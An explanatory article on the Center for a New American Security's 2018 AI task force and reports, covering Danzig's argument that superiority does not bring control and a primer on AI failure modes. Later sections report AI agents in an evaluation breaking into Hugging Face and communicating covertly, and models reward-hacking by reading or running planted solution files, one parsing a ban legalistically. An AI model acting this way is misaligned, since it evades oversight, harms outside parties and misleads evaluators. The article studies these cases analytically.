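# The Center for a New American Security's Work on Artificial Intelligence in 2018

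## CNAS and the launch of its AI task force

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that studies US defence and foreign policy. On 15 March 2018 it launched a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and by the end of July its staff and affiliates had published several reports on how AI might affect war and the balance of power. The recurring concerns in these reports are that the United States might fall behind in AI and that states hurrying to use AI might lose control of it.

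CNAS describes itself in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as independent, bipartisan and nonprofit. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007, and people have moved between it and the government ever since. Robert Work, for example, ran CNAS, left to become deputy secretary of defense in 2014, and came back after leaving the Pentagon in July 2017.

Most of the AI in question was machine learning, in which a program learns to do a task from examples or simulated practice, without a programmer writing out the rules. The systems of 2018 were narrow AI: each performed well at one kind of task and could not apply that skill to others. Defence planners considered them in light of two older ideas. Technological superiority is the US military's aim of having better technology than any possible opponent. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by convincing it that an attack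 would fail or do it too much harm. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot take a given action until a person approves it.

### From the Initiative to the Task Force

The Task Force grew out of a research project, the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative. *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz, 2017) announced the project on 25 July 2017, less than eight months before the Task Force launched. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, led the Initiative, which studied how AI would change conflict and power. On 1 November 2017, the Initiative held an all-day *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* for technology leaders and policymakers. That same month, the CNAS researcher Elsa Kania published *Battlefield Singularity*, on the Chinese military's plans for AI.

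In its *Research Agenda*, CNAS included safety among the Initiative's questions. It asked how likely a "race to the bottom" was, with competitors cutting safety for fear that others would field a system first, and whether preventing one would require rivals to cooperate. Its researchers wrote that an arms race without any concern for safety "would be harmful to everyone".

The AI reports of 2018 came out in this order:

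- **February:** *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Reading List* credits it to researchers from several organisations, among them OpenAI, CNAS itself, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **June:** *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know*, a primer by Scharre and Michael Horowitz on how AI works and how it fails.
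- **June:** *Technology Roulette*, in which Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued that military superiority does not bring control.
- **July:** *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, by Horowitz, Scharre and four colleagues, on uses of AI and its social effects.
- **25 July:** the last part of the Horowitz and Scharre series, on competition between states, from CNAS (2018).

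### Members, aims and interests

Work chaired the Task Force with Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Scharre was executive director, and Horowitz, who taught at the University of Pennsylvania, was research director. CNAS (2018) named fourteen other members in the launch release. Five held university posts, among them Ed Felten of Princeton and Mary Cummings of Duke. Tim Hwang came from a Harvard–MIT programme on AI ethics. BAE Systems was the only large weapons maker represented. Shivon Zilis worked for both OpenAI and Neuralink, Greg Akers for Cisco, and Flournoy for the consultancy WestExec Advisors. SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, joined as partner, and its founder, Amir Husain, became a member. The release did not include the terms of the partnership.

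CNAS published a *Transcript* (2018) of the launch briefing, where Scharre set out five aims, three of them about keeping up or staying ahead. The first was for the United States to stay a world leader in AI research. The second was for the federal government to have the contracts, tools and staff to use what US companies build. The third was for the country to prepare for malicious uses of AI, of which Scharre saw early signs in Russian Twitter bots and the Islamic State's home-made explosive drones. The fourth, the only one about keeping AI under control, was for the government's own uses to be safe, robust and transparent, and to respect privacy and the laws of armed conflict. The fifth was for the country to stay competitive while AI reshapes its economy.

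Husain's remarks on procurement suggest what this mix of people could bring. He said that young companies struggle to get security clearances, and that the military certifies only whole systems, even when just one layer of software has changed. He recalled telling a NATO official that an acquisition cycle of five to seven years made no sense in a field with "a revolution every 60 days". An academic panel would have struggled to provide this testimony. But Husain's company sold AI to the Air Force, and he was asking for easier purchasing and more federal money.

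Work also had a business interest. Raytheon (2017), the missile maker, elected him a director on 14 August 2017, weeks after he left the Pentagon, and nominated him for another year in 2018. The Task Force's member list gave his affiliation only as CNAS. SparkCognition (2019) announced on 1 July 2019 that Work had joined its advisory board. A week later, Washington Technology's *System High's board adds Robert Work* (2019) reported that he had joined the boards of System High and the data analytics firm HawkEye 360. *SparkCognition Launches Government-Focused AI Subsidiary With DoD Vets as Board Members* (Edwards, 2020) reported that he and Husain had become directors of a new SparkCognition subsidiary for government work in 2020. Work already held the Raytheon seat when the Task Force launched in March 2018, but the SparkCognition posts came more than a year later, so they are not evidence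 of his motives at the time.

CNAS takes money from defence and technology firms. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on a conservative watchdog site, reproduces CNAS's donor list for fiscal 2020. Northrop Grumman gave at least $500,000, Cisco between $100,000 and $249,999, and BAE Systems and Raytheon between $50,000 and $99,999 each. Northrop Grumman was still in CNAS's top band of donors in the year to September 2024, along with Microsoft and Amazon. These gifts were made in later years and to the whole institution, so they show a standing relationship with the industry but not who paid for the Task Force.

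No task force member in 2018 came from a disarmament or human rights group. That probably mattered as much as any single company's membership, since no member had a professional reason to ask whether the military should adopt AI at all.

### The briefing of 15 March 2018

Work compared AI mainly to the Space Race. He said it was as important as competition in space had been during the Cold War, when the country created a space agency and drew a generation of scientists and engineers into government. He first raised a national AI agency as a question for the Task Force. Later, when a reporter asked how the Pentagon could get Silicon Valley firms to work with it, he said he believed the country should have one. The agency would settle intellectual property questions and combine the strengths of military laboratories with those of industry. He thought none of this would happen without a push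 from the White House and leadership in Congress and the Defense Department.

Work himself noted that the precision weapons and battle networks of the 1970s and 1980s came out of government laboratories, whereas the AI revolution was under way across US industry. This difference weakens the comparison, because a NASA for AI would have had to steer development that companies were already paying for.

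Husain said the space programme had taken 3 to 4.5 percent of the federal budget for about a decade, while the government was spending some $1.2 billion a year on AI. He contrasted this with a Chinese figure of $150 billion, which he first tied to 2030 and later gave as spending "a year". The Chinese figure is unreliable. CNAS staff wrote 21 months later, in *The American AI Century* (2019), that complete annual figures for Chinese government spending on AI were not publicly available.

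Aaron Mehta of *Defense News* then asked whether the United States was falling behind. The head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had recently said that the country was still ahead of China. Work refused to think in those terms and wanted officials to act as though the two countries were even. He doubted that anyone could build a two-decade lead in a technology so widely available. Husain gave a figure of five years, which he took from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. That figure assumed that current trends would continue, with foreign students going elsewhere, federal funding staying flat and China remaining free to collect huge amounts of data. Deep learning, the form of machine learning behind the recent advances, needs large amounts of data. Husain pointed to five million surveillance cameras and to the Chinese drones that US allies had bought after Washington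 declined to sell them American ones. He argued that data from the Chinese drones went back to China and improved the next model.

He did not say what would happen after five years. In context, he most plausibly meant that the American lead would be gone, which would put the date around March 2023. But the number was second-hand, and he gave no measure of leadership that anyone could later use to check it. Minutes later, Work also cited Schmidt, who he said had come home from a match played by AlphaGo, Google's Go program, thinking that the United States would be lucky to be one year ahead.

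Work also denied that this was an arms race. The Task Force would not approach AI that way, he said, "but without question China is the pacing competitor", the rival against which a country measures its own progress. He meant economic competition first, and cited President Eisenhower's view that economic competitiveness comes before military questions. The distinction is real, but Work had trouble keeping to it. He had already told reporters to think "we're in a tough race", and he ended by warning that China was working to offset American strengths with new technology and that the United States had to respond more aggressively. By January 2020 he had dropped the caution, saying "We want America to win the AI technology race", according to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020).

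Work predicted that democracies would try to keep humans in the loop, or at least "on the loop", supervising a machine that acts by itself, while authoritarian states might not. As evidence, he cited a Soviet plan for a fully automated system of targeting and guided weapons. Scharre added that Chinese officials, unlike American ones, had not spoken publicly about human responsibility for the use of force. Neither point is strong evidence of what China would do, which Work conceded "remains to be seen".

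Safety got less time. When Daniel Cebul of *Defense News* asked how much control anyone would have over AI, Scharre talked about faults in existing systems. They can learn the wrong thing and are vulnerable to spoofing attacks, in which someone feeds a system inputs designed to make it misread them. An airport scanner that uses AI to recognise objects in luggage would need safeguards against that. The danger that states would cut corners because they feared each other was on the Initiative's own agenda but hardly came up.

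Cebul also asked what the Task Force would produce, and Scharre replied that this was "a little bit TBD". CNAS had chosen members with differing views and did not intend to make them sign a list of agreed recommendations. Instead, the members would inform the centre's own reports. Work still hoped for recommendations, and spoke of the next 18 months.

### The National Security Commission and the end of the Task Force

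On 20 March 2018, five days after the launch, Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a bill to create an independent commission on AI and defence (Doubleday, *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*, 2018). The timing alone does not suggest that CNAS prompted the bill, because legislation on that scale takes more than five days to draft. The bill did not advance beyond subcommittees, according to ProPublica's *H.R.5356* (2018). Congress instead created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the annual defence act.

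Schmidt and Work led the Commission. Digital Watch's *Members appointed to the US National Security Commission for Artificial Intelligence* called them co-chairs, but Schmidt signed NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) as chairman and Work signed it as vice chairman. Moore, by then at Google, was another of the fifteen commissioners. Five of the Commission's sixteen listed advisers had belonged to the Task Force or its research team in 2018: Scharre, Horowitz, Kania, Brendan McCord and Kathleen Fisher. The Commission also consulted CNAS, along with well over a hundred other organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

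With so many people in common, CNAS probably influenced the Commission, but these ties don't show what that influence changed. On 11 September 2019, about 18 months after the launch, Scharre sent an email sharing the draft of a forthcoming CNAS report on AI and noting "a lot of overlap" with the Commission's work. The Commission's executive director forwarded it to the staff within eight minutes, according to records that EPIC (2020), a privacy group, published after a freedom of information request. The email proves that CNAS had a channel to the Commission, but not that the draft changed anything. An endnote in the Commission's interim report is better evidence of influence. It cites the June primer and Danzig's *Technology Roulette* for the warning that AI systems reacting to one another could do harm before their users can respond. The Commission's report thus brought to Congress an idea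 from the 2018 reports, the worry about control that had received so little time at the launch.

The draft was most likely *The American AI Century*, a plan for a national AI strategy that CNAS published on 17 December 2019. Its 25 recommendations include $25 billion a year in federal AI research funding by fiscal 2025, more visas for skilled workers and joint export controls on chip-making equipment. At the event in January 2020, Work called it a report from "the AI Task Force and the AI group". Scharre was more exact, naming three staff members, Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen, as its authors and thanking the Task Force for contributing. It was therefore a staff report written with the members' help, much as he had foreseen in 2018. Work's foreword repeats the comparison with the space race, but none of the recommendations is for a national AI agency.

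CNAS (2021) announced new leaders for the Task Force on 19 August 2021. Sarah Sewall of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, joined Work as co-chair, and Rasser became executive director. The list of ordinary members had grown from 14 to 31 and now included people from Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Booz Allen, as well as Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Jessica Cussins Newman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Husain was no longer listed. The Task Force ended in 2023, and CNAS's page on the *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)* gives no reason.

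CNAS continued to work on AI, and in March 2025 it began a new project on AI in future warfare (CNAS, 2025). In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and promised to win it as the country had won the space race. CNAS published the plan with comments from its researchers (CNAS, 2025). Work had made the same comparison seven years earlier, but so had others, as he acknowledged at the time, and nothing in the plan's text links the comparison to him.

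## Danzig's argument that military superiority does not bring control

CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) is entirely about control, which got little time at the March briefing. Its author, Richard Danzig, was Secretary of the Navy from November 1998 to January 2001. According to the University of Oxford's notice for a talk he gave there on the report, also titled *Technology Roulette*, he later worked mainly as a consultant to US intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. CNAS dated the report 30 May 2018 and launched it on 4 June. Scharre hosted the launch, and the panel included officials from DARPA and from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, so Danzig was addressing some of the people who decide which new technologies the government funds.

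Danzig writes about synthetic biology and autonomous systems as well as AI. He accepts that the US military has good reasons to seek technological superiority, but argues that superiority "is not synonymous with security".

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on global catastrophic risks, recommended $260,000 for this work in August 2017, when Danzig had already drafted the manuscript. The money was for revising and publishing it, holding a workshop and giving about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy said it broadly shared his concerns, especially his view that the national security community should think more about accidents and emergent risks, and thought his experience made him a good person to make that case to the community. In September 2018, it recommended another $400,352 so that he could continue sharing these ideas with US officials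 and take them to national security leaders abroad.

The draft came first, so the funder chose to support an argument it already agreed with rather than commissioning one. It spent more on spreading the argument than on finishing the report.

### How the pursuit of superiority raises the risk

Danzig's argument starts with the new technologies, which he calls complex, opaque, novel and interactive. He expects them to produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, meaning behaviour that arises when systems interact and that nobody designed into any one of them. He counts all of these as loss of control, and he expects the American national security establishment to lose control on a number of occasions.

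Military superiority is usually justified as a way to strengthen deterrence. Danzig replies that deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. The threat of retaliation cannot stop a missile battery from misidentifying a friendly aircraft. His reply is weaker for sabotage, since a saboteur can fear retaliation. In its description of the report, CNAS claims only that deterrence is a poor tool against accidents and emergent effects.

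Danzig writes that new technology almost always spreads soon after its invention, and that the militaries that acquire it are likely to have less ambitious and less well-funded safety programmes than America's. Each new owner also adds systems that can interact with everyone else's. Progress towards superiority should therefore make loss of control more likely.

The interactions matter because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems. In an example that is not Danzig's own, ten systems form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and twenty form 190. Even if better engineering halved the chance of a harmful interaction within each pair, going from ten systems to twenty would more than double the expected number of harmful interactions, because half of 190 is 95. To keep that number level, engineers would have to cut the risk per pair by a little over three-quarters.

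But this count holds only if every system can meet every other. If each meets only four others, ten systems form 20 pairs and twenty form 40, so halving the risk per pair exactly offsets the increase. The worry is therefore greatest for systems that share a network or a crowded battlefield.

Danzig does not quantify the danger, and he writes that nobody can estimate it reliably. He also sees no way to eliminate it or even to stop it from growing. This is candid, but it means he cannot show that the added risk outweighs the benefits of superiority. It also weakens his case in budget meetings, where people can usually estimate the cost of a delay but not the cost of an accident that was avoided.

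Much also depends on how far American work speeds up other countries' work. If China would build a given system by the same date anyway, American restraint would prevent only American accidents. If rivals mostly copy, steal or react to American work, restraint would also slow the technology's spread. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), an article based on an interview with Danzig, cites the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as proof that no country keeps a monopoly for long. But the first satellite was Soviet, and none of these cases shows how quickly rivals would have moved without an American lead to follow.

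### Nuclear weapons, aviation and computing

Danzig bases his expectations on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. Breaking Defense illustrates these expectations with cases from his work and other sources. The United States accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, neither of which detonated. It also underestimated the yield of a test at Bikini Atoll, exposing more than 600 people to dangerous radiation. On Air France flight 447, a minor sensor fault caused the autopilot to switch off, and a junior pilot took over and pulled up until the aircraft stalled, killing all 228 people on board.

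The nuclear cases are good evidence that accidents happen even with weapons whose dangers everyone understands, but they are less useful for judging how bad future accidents will be. None of them started a war, and it is hard to know how much of that was due to safeguards and how much to luck.

Danzig draws on the example of computing, where digital systems became indispensable while they were still insecure. He concludes that restoring control over a technology once people depend on it is extremely costly and perhaps impossible, so efforts to keep control have to start at the design stage.

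### The human in the loop

Breaking Defense reported that Pentagon officials answered such fears by saying a human would always have the final say on lethal force. Danzig considered keeping humans in the loop "of little and declining benefit".

One difficulty is that pilots and missile crews mostly see data that software has already combined and interpreted. In a hypothetical example from Breaking Defense, a system mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. The person approving the strike might have no independent evidence and no time to look for any. In a similar case during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet as hostile. The operator did not override it in time, and both crewmen died.

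The benefit shrinks further as machines become faster and harder to understand. Emergent effects also reduce it, because a person who approves one system's action may not know how a dozen others will respond.

Danzig uses the outbreak of war in 1914 as an example of a system running out of control. The great powers had railways, telegraphs and mobilisation plans that they had never used together on such a scale. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. He had the authority to decide, but the planners had left him almost no alternatives. The comparison fits an AI system that helps write war plans better than it fits a weapon that needs human approval before each shot.

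Later work mostly supports Danzig. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how people weaken their control over automated systems by relying on them too much, even when other information contradicts them. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. Requiring an operator to confirm the machine's actions was supposed to guarantee safety, but its software had several dangerous flaws, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal.

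*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, blames decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors that made users likely to fail. This is close to Danzig's view that safety has to come from the design. But operators in accidents like these had poor tools, so the accidents do not show that a trained person with independent information and enough time adds nothing to safety.

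Some recent writers see human review as a drawback in itself. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that requiring human control can cause accidents by adding to the load on people under stress. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says a review step may be both a safeguard and a disadvantage against a faster opponent. Danzig's conclusion in 2018 was more modest. He told Breaking Defense that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think".

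Danzig's view conflicts less than it seems to with Work's prediction in March about democracies and humans in the loop, and with the June primer's call for human oversight. Work was contrasting how democracies and authoritarian states would delegate the use of force, while Danzig was asking whether a person's approval prevents accidents. A government can insist on human decisions for legal and moral reasons while admitting that they do little for safety. Danzig mainly disagrees with anyone who treats the human as the main safeguard, as the Pentagon did in its promise.

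In September, CNAS (2018) published a commentary warning that accidents could make conflicts spiral out of control if humans ceded "effective control" of war to machines. Danzig argues that humans can lose effective control even when they still launch the weapons themselves.

### What Danzig recommends

The report makes five recommendations. Broadly, Danzig wants the military to plan for accidents, build systems that fail less badly, and work with its opponents.

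Danzig asks planners to assume that accidents, emergent effects and sabotage will happen to the United States. He argues that the military should shift some of its energy from preparing for hostile acts to preparing for unintended ones, and that designers should look beyond efficiency to features that limit the damage from a failure and make recovery easier. In the interview with Breaking Defense, he suggested built-in off switches like the one in Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and was set to shut down after a certain time. He also wanted more use of red teams, outsiders who look for flaws that a project's own staff have missed. Military systems are harder to test fully than civilian ones, because a self-driving car can practise on real roads but no exercise can fully reproduce what an enemy will do.

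Secrecy is another obstacle. *Cypherpunks: The Vast Conflict* (2018), a post on a cybersecurity policy blog, quotes Danzig as saying that the security establishment tends to hide these problems and avoid potentially disruptive outsiders. This leaves programmes with so few supporters that an accident or leak can provoke an overreaction.

The report also reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, used before starting new programmes. It covers how long a major rival or a well-funded terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the agency would regret developing it if someone leaked, stole or copied it. It also covers how foreign intelligence services might misread the programme, whether defences could come before or alongside offensive uses, and what would make the technology harder to steal or mass-produce. The last item is which red teams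 could help answer these questions. The checklist is practical, and the question about regret could stop a programme before it starts. But it is mainly about proliferation and doesn't cover how the technology might fail by accident in American hands.

Danzig describes his diplomatic proposals as the most demanding. He wants the United States and its opponents to pursue agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties, because one country's accident can harm another, whether it releases a pathogen, a computer virus, radiation or an AI system.

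### Slowing down and cooperating with rivals

The blog post agrees with Danzig about humans in the loop but rejects his remedy, arguing that "we're in a race" and that slowing technological development offers no way out. This overstates what Danzig asks for, since his summary does not call for a general slowdown and CNAS says the report accepts superiority as an appropriate priority. He does give commanders a reason to delay particular systems. A weapon that shoots down allied aircraft reduces a force's fighting power, so fielding it first may be no advantage. Commanders have less reason to delay a system that works well alone and causes trouble only in combination with others, because its owner gets the benefit while everyone shares the risk.

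A CNAS commentary in Foreign Affairs the following spring (2019) went further. It argued that the real danger for each country was a rush by everyone to deploy unsafe AI, rather than falling behind. One country's caution will not end this race to the bottom if the others keep rushing.

Much therefore depends on whether rivals would cooperate. Danzig's model is nuclear arms control, which he told Breaking Defense had been laborious and imperfect but had made the world safer. There were nine nuclear powers in 2018, though many experts in the 1960s had expected dozens, and governments had hotlines and inspections. Danzig had applied this thinking to computers in an earlier report. It proposed talking to Russia and China about the danger that insecure computers pose to nuclear command and warning systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*.

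Danzig himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison: nuclear weapons were easier to contain because they cannot copy themselves or change their own controlling code. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and change very quickly. Inspectors who can count missiles would struggle to confirm what a piece of software can do.

That is a serious problem for treaties that set limits. It matters less for reporting systems and contingency plans, since a government can warn a rival about a malfunctioning drone without letting anyone inspect its code. But a government that reports a failure also reveals where it is vulnerable. The modest proposals therefore seem achievable where an accident would frighten both sides, and the ambitious ones much less so.

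### Danzig's later work and the Hugging Face break-in

Danzig (2022) developed his ideas about control in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He argues that testing a machine carefully before accepting it for use will not be enough if the machine keeps changing. He compares AI systems to junior officials, whom organisations put on probation, supervise, audit, and then promote or remove. The comparison fills a gap in the 2018 summary, which concentrates on design and on coping with failures. But he notes that controls on bureaucracies and markets took centuries to develop, and that there will be much less time to develop them for AI.

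By 2025 his main complaint was that the government was too slow. Danzig (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* that national security officials urgently need to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. In a ChinaTalk interview that July, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call but needed "to get out of bed". He said that AI helps people both defend and attack software, and that whoever moves first has an advantage that is "significant but perishable".

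This is closer to his 2018 position than it sounds. He had never opposed superiority, and repairing one's own software before an enemy attacks it is the kind of preparation he wanted then. But he also told ChinaTalk that the first mover could plant exploits (hidden means of attack) in an opponent's software as a deterrent. That idea is harder to reconcile with the earlier report, because planting exploits would add hidden interactions between the two countries' systems and make the opponent less willing to share controls.

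CNAS returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership* (Egan, 2025). The title presents risk management as a way for the United States to lead, which Washington would probably accept more readily than Danzig's warning that getting ahead creates risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that agents which were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

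This is close to what Danzig meant by an emergent effect, and deterrence was irrelevant because no hostile government had ordered the attack. It also harmed an outside organisation, which fits his warning that accidents would harm people who had not caused them. But it happened during a company's test, so it is not evidence about how armed forces handle such systems. It also does not fit his expectation that weaker safety standards abroad would magnify the danger, since OpenAI is a leading American AI company.

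## The June primer on how AI works and how it fails

On 19 June, Scharre and Horowitz published CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for officials who needed the basics. Danzig's report, which CNAS had launched two weeks earlier, was for people who already ran technology programmes. Work wrote in the primer's preface that he hoped it would lead to a healthy debate about using AI responsibly, and that it would give the Task Force its direction.

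Scharre and Horowitz compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Earlier industrial revolutions produced special-purpose machines that took over physical work, and AI was now doing the same for mental work. Such a machine can be worth having even if it doesn't beat the best human, because it may be cheaper, faster or easier to copy. Tax software, for example, does much of an accountant's job for people with no training. They expected the change to take decades.

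### Learning from data and from games

A program that learns from labelled data might train on millions of pictures marked "apple" or "tomato" until it can tell them apart in new pictures. Writing rules for this would be hard, since both are round, red and shiny with a green stem. With unlabelled data, a program sorts examples into clusters and picks out the ones that fit none of them, which is how a bank might spot a fraudulent payment. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, gets feedback such as a game score, and does more of whatever raised the score.

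Scharre and Horowitz took much of their evidence from games. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was first trained on 30 million human moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human moves by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the earlier version 100 games to zero.

CNAS wrote that machine learning could match or beat humans at tasks with a clear measure of success, a limited range of options, and enough real or simulated data. Go meets all three conditions. A battle has no agreed measure of success, and an enemy can do things that nobody put into the simulation, so success at such games is weak evidence of how well AI would fight.

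The primer's account of narrow AI has aged worst. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had to train a separate version of its AlphaZero program for each game it played. Scharre and Horowitz called general AI "hypothetical", although they mentioned a new DeepMind system that could perform 30 tasks in a simulated world. By August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, had given the same five models 89 computing tasks without retraining them between tasks. The tasks included choosing a chess move, installing Windows 3.11, modernising old business software and solving a DNA assembly problem.

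### Failures that need no attacker

Scharre and Horowitz blamed the narrowness of AI systems for their brittleness, the tendency to fail suddenly when conditions change. A brittle system cannot detect that its situation has changed and that its behaviour no longer fits. General models have not solved the problem, which suggests that narrowness is not the only cause.

General models are still brittle, though some are much more so than others. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested vision-language models, which can find an object in a picture from a written request. One of them, InternVL3-2B, located the person in 98.7 percent of everyday photographs but in only 27.6 percent of street scenes taken from a moving vehicle. Qwen3-VL-2B, a model of the same size, fell only from 99.4 to 90.3 percent. Because the models differ so much,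 a buyer has to test each one in the conditions where it will be used.

Unrepresentative training data causes similar problems. The primer's example is Amazon's Alexa, which misheard a toddler's request for a children's song and searched for adult content, perhaps because its training had included too few small children. The problem is more worrying for armed forces, which cannot realistically simulate war and so might discover gaps in a system's training only in combat.

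Scharre and Horowitz treat unpredictability as partly a benefit. The programmer of a chess program cannot predict which move it will make, and the program would be of no use if they could. Unpredictability becomes a problem when a system does something outside the range its user expected. Explaining a system's behaviour afterwards is a separate problem. Engineers can trace the behaviour of a rule-based program to a rule, but a neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of thousands of connections. It may correctly label a picture as a school bus without anyone being able to say which features led to that label.

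Two more failures come from badly chosen goals. A side effect is harm that a system does while pursuing its goal because the designer forgot to rule it out. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and other researchers had illustrated this with an imaginary cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Reward hacking happens when a system technically achieves its goal in a way the designer did not want. A program playing a boat-racing game circled through targets that kept reappearing, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers to its test and got a perfect score.

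The primer applies both ideas to a system that defends a network against malware. The system might learn that people bring in much of the malware and lock them out, which CNAS counts as a side effect. Or it might take a computer offline so that no malware could reach it, which counts as reward hacking. The two are hard to tell apart here because in both cases the designer forgot to specify that people still needed to use the computers.

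A system can also work perfectly and still cause an accident if its user misunderstands it. The primer cites Air France flight 447 and a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on autopilot. It argues that observers often blame the operator when the fault lies in how person and machine communicate. The risk is greater in armed forces, where one group designs a system, another decides to field it and a third uses it. Yet the primer's remedy for brittleness is a human supervisor who can step in, and who would depend on the same communication. The primer does not answer Danzig's doubts about human oversight, which apply to this remedy.

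### Reward hacking in current models

The primer's examples of reward hacking came mostly from games and simulations, but the behaviour now appears in the general models that companies sell for office and software work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one task on which OpenAI's o3 model eventually reward-hacked in every run. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common in one set of tasks as in another. METR suggested this might be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

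To measure the problem, Roth and colleagues put each task's solution and tests in a folder that the model could open, along with a note on what the files were for, and used software to record any access. They then varied the instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which each model used the planted files.

| Model | No added instruction | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
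|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column is the weakest evidence, since a model with no instructions might reasonably treat a file in its workspace as fair to use. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it. The general warning is more realistic, because designers seldom know in advance which loophole a system will find. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models but didn't work for Gemini. Even the explicit ban left room for the kind of legalism the primer describes. In one run, GLM-5.2 had already run the forbidden files, and it noted in its written reasoning that the instruction prohibited only reading them.

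Current models write out their reasoning, which the image classifiers of 2018 did not do, but a written explanation can be an excuse. In one task, after the general warning, Gemini's reasoning described using the planted solution as "valid problem-solving".

The rate of reward hacking varies widely between tests. When Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other tests, the rates were 78 to 100 percent on one and at most 2 percent on the other. The results show that models can cheat even when told clearly what the designer wants, but all of these were coding tests, so we can't infer from them how often a military system would cheat.

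### The $23 million textbook, Knight Capital and "flash war"

System accidents come from interactions between parts that may each work as intended. The primer's example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out how it happened in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, which he posted on 22 April 2011 (Gregory 2011, *The Genetics of Book Price Design*).

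Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. Hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin because it planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in.

Each round therefore raised the price by about 26.8 percent (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684). According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, bordeebook's price was $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's laboratory first noticed the listing. Profnath's next price would have been about $2,194,441, and bordeebook's next about $2,788,233. After *n* rounds, bordeebook's price is $2,198,177.95 × 1.2684ⁿ, which reaches the peak at *n* = 10.

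Either rule could have run safely for years against a seller with a fixed price. Together they made prices climb because the product of their multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had added a margin of only 0.1 percent, the product would have been just under 1 and prices would have slowly fallen.

Nobody was hurt, and people had plenty of time to notice. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same two rules, the prices would have taken about 51 days to climb back to their peak. The case is good evidence that simple programs can interact badly, but it provides no evidence for the other half of the primer's warning, that machines may do damage faster than people can respond.

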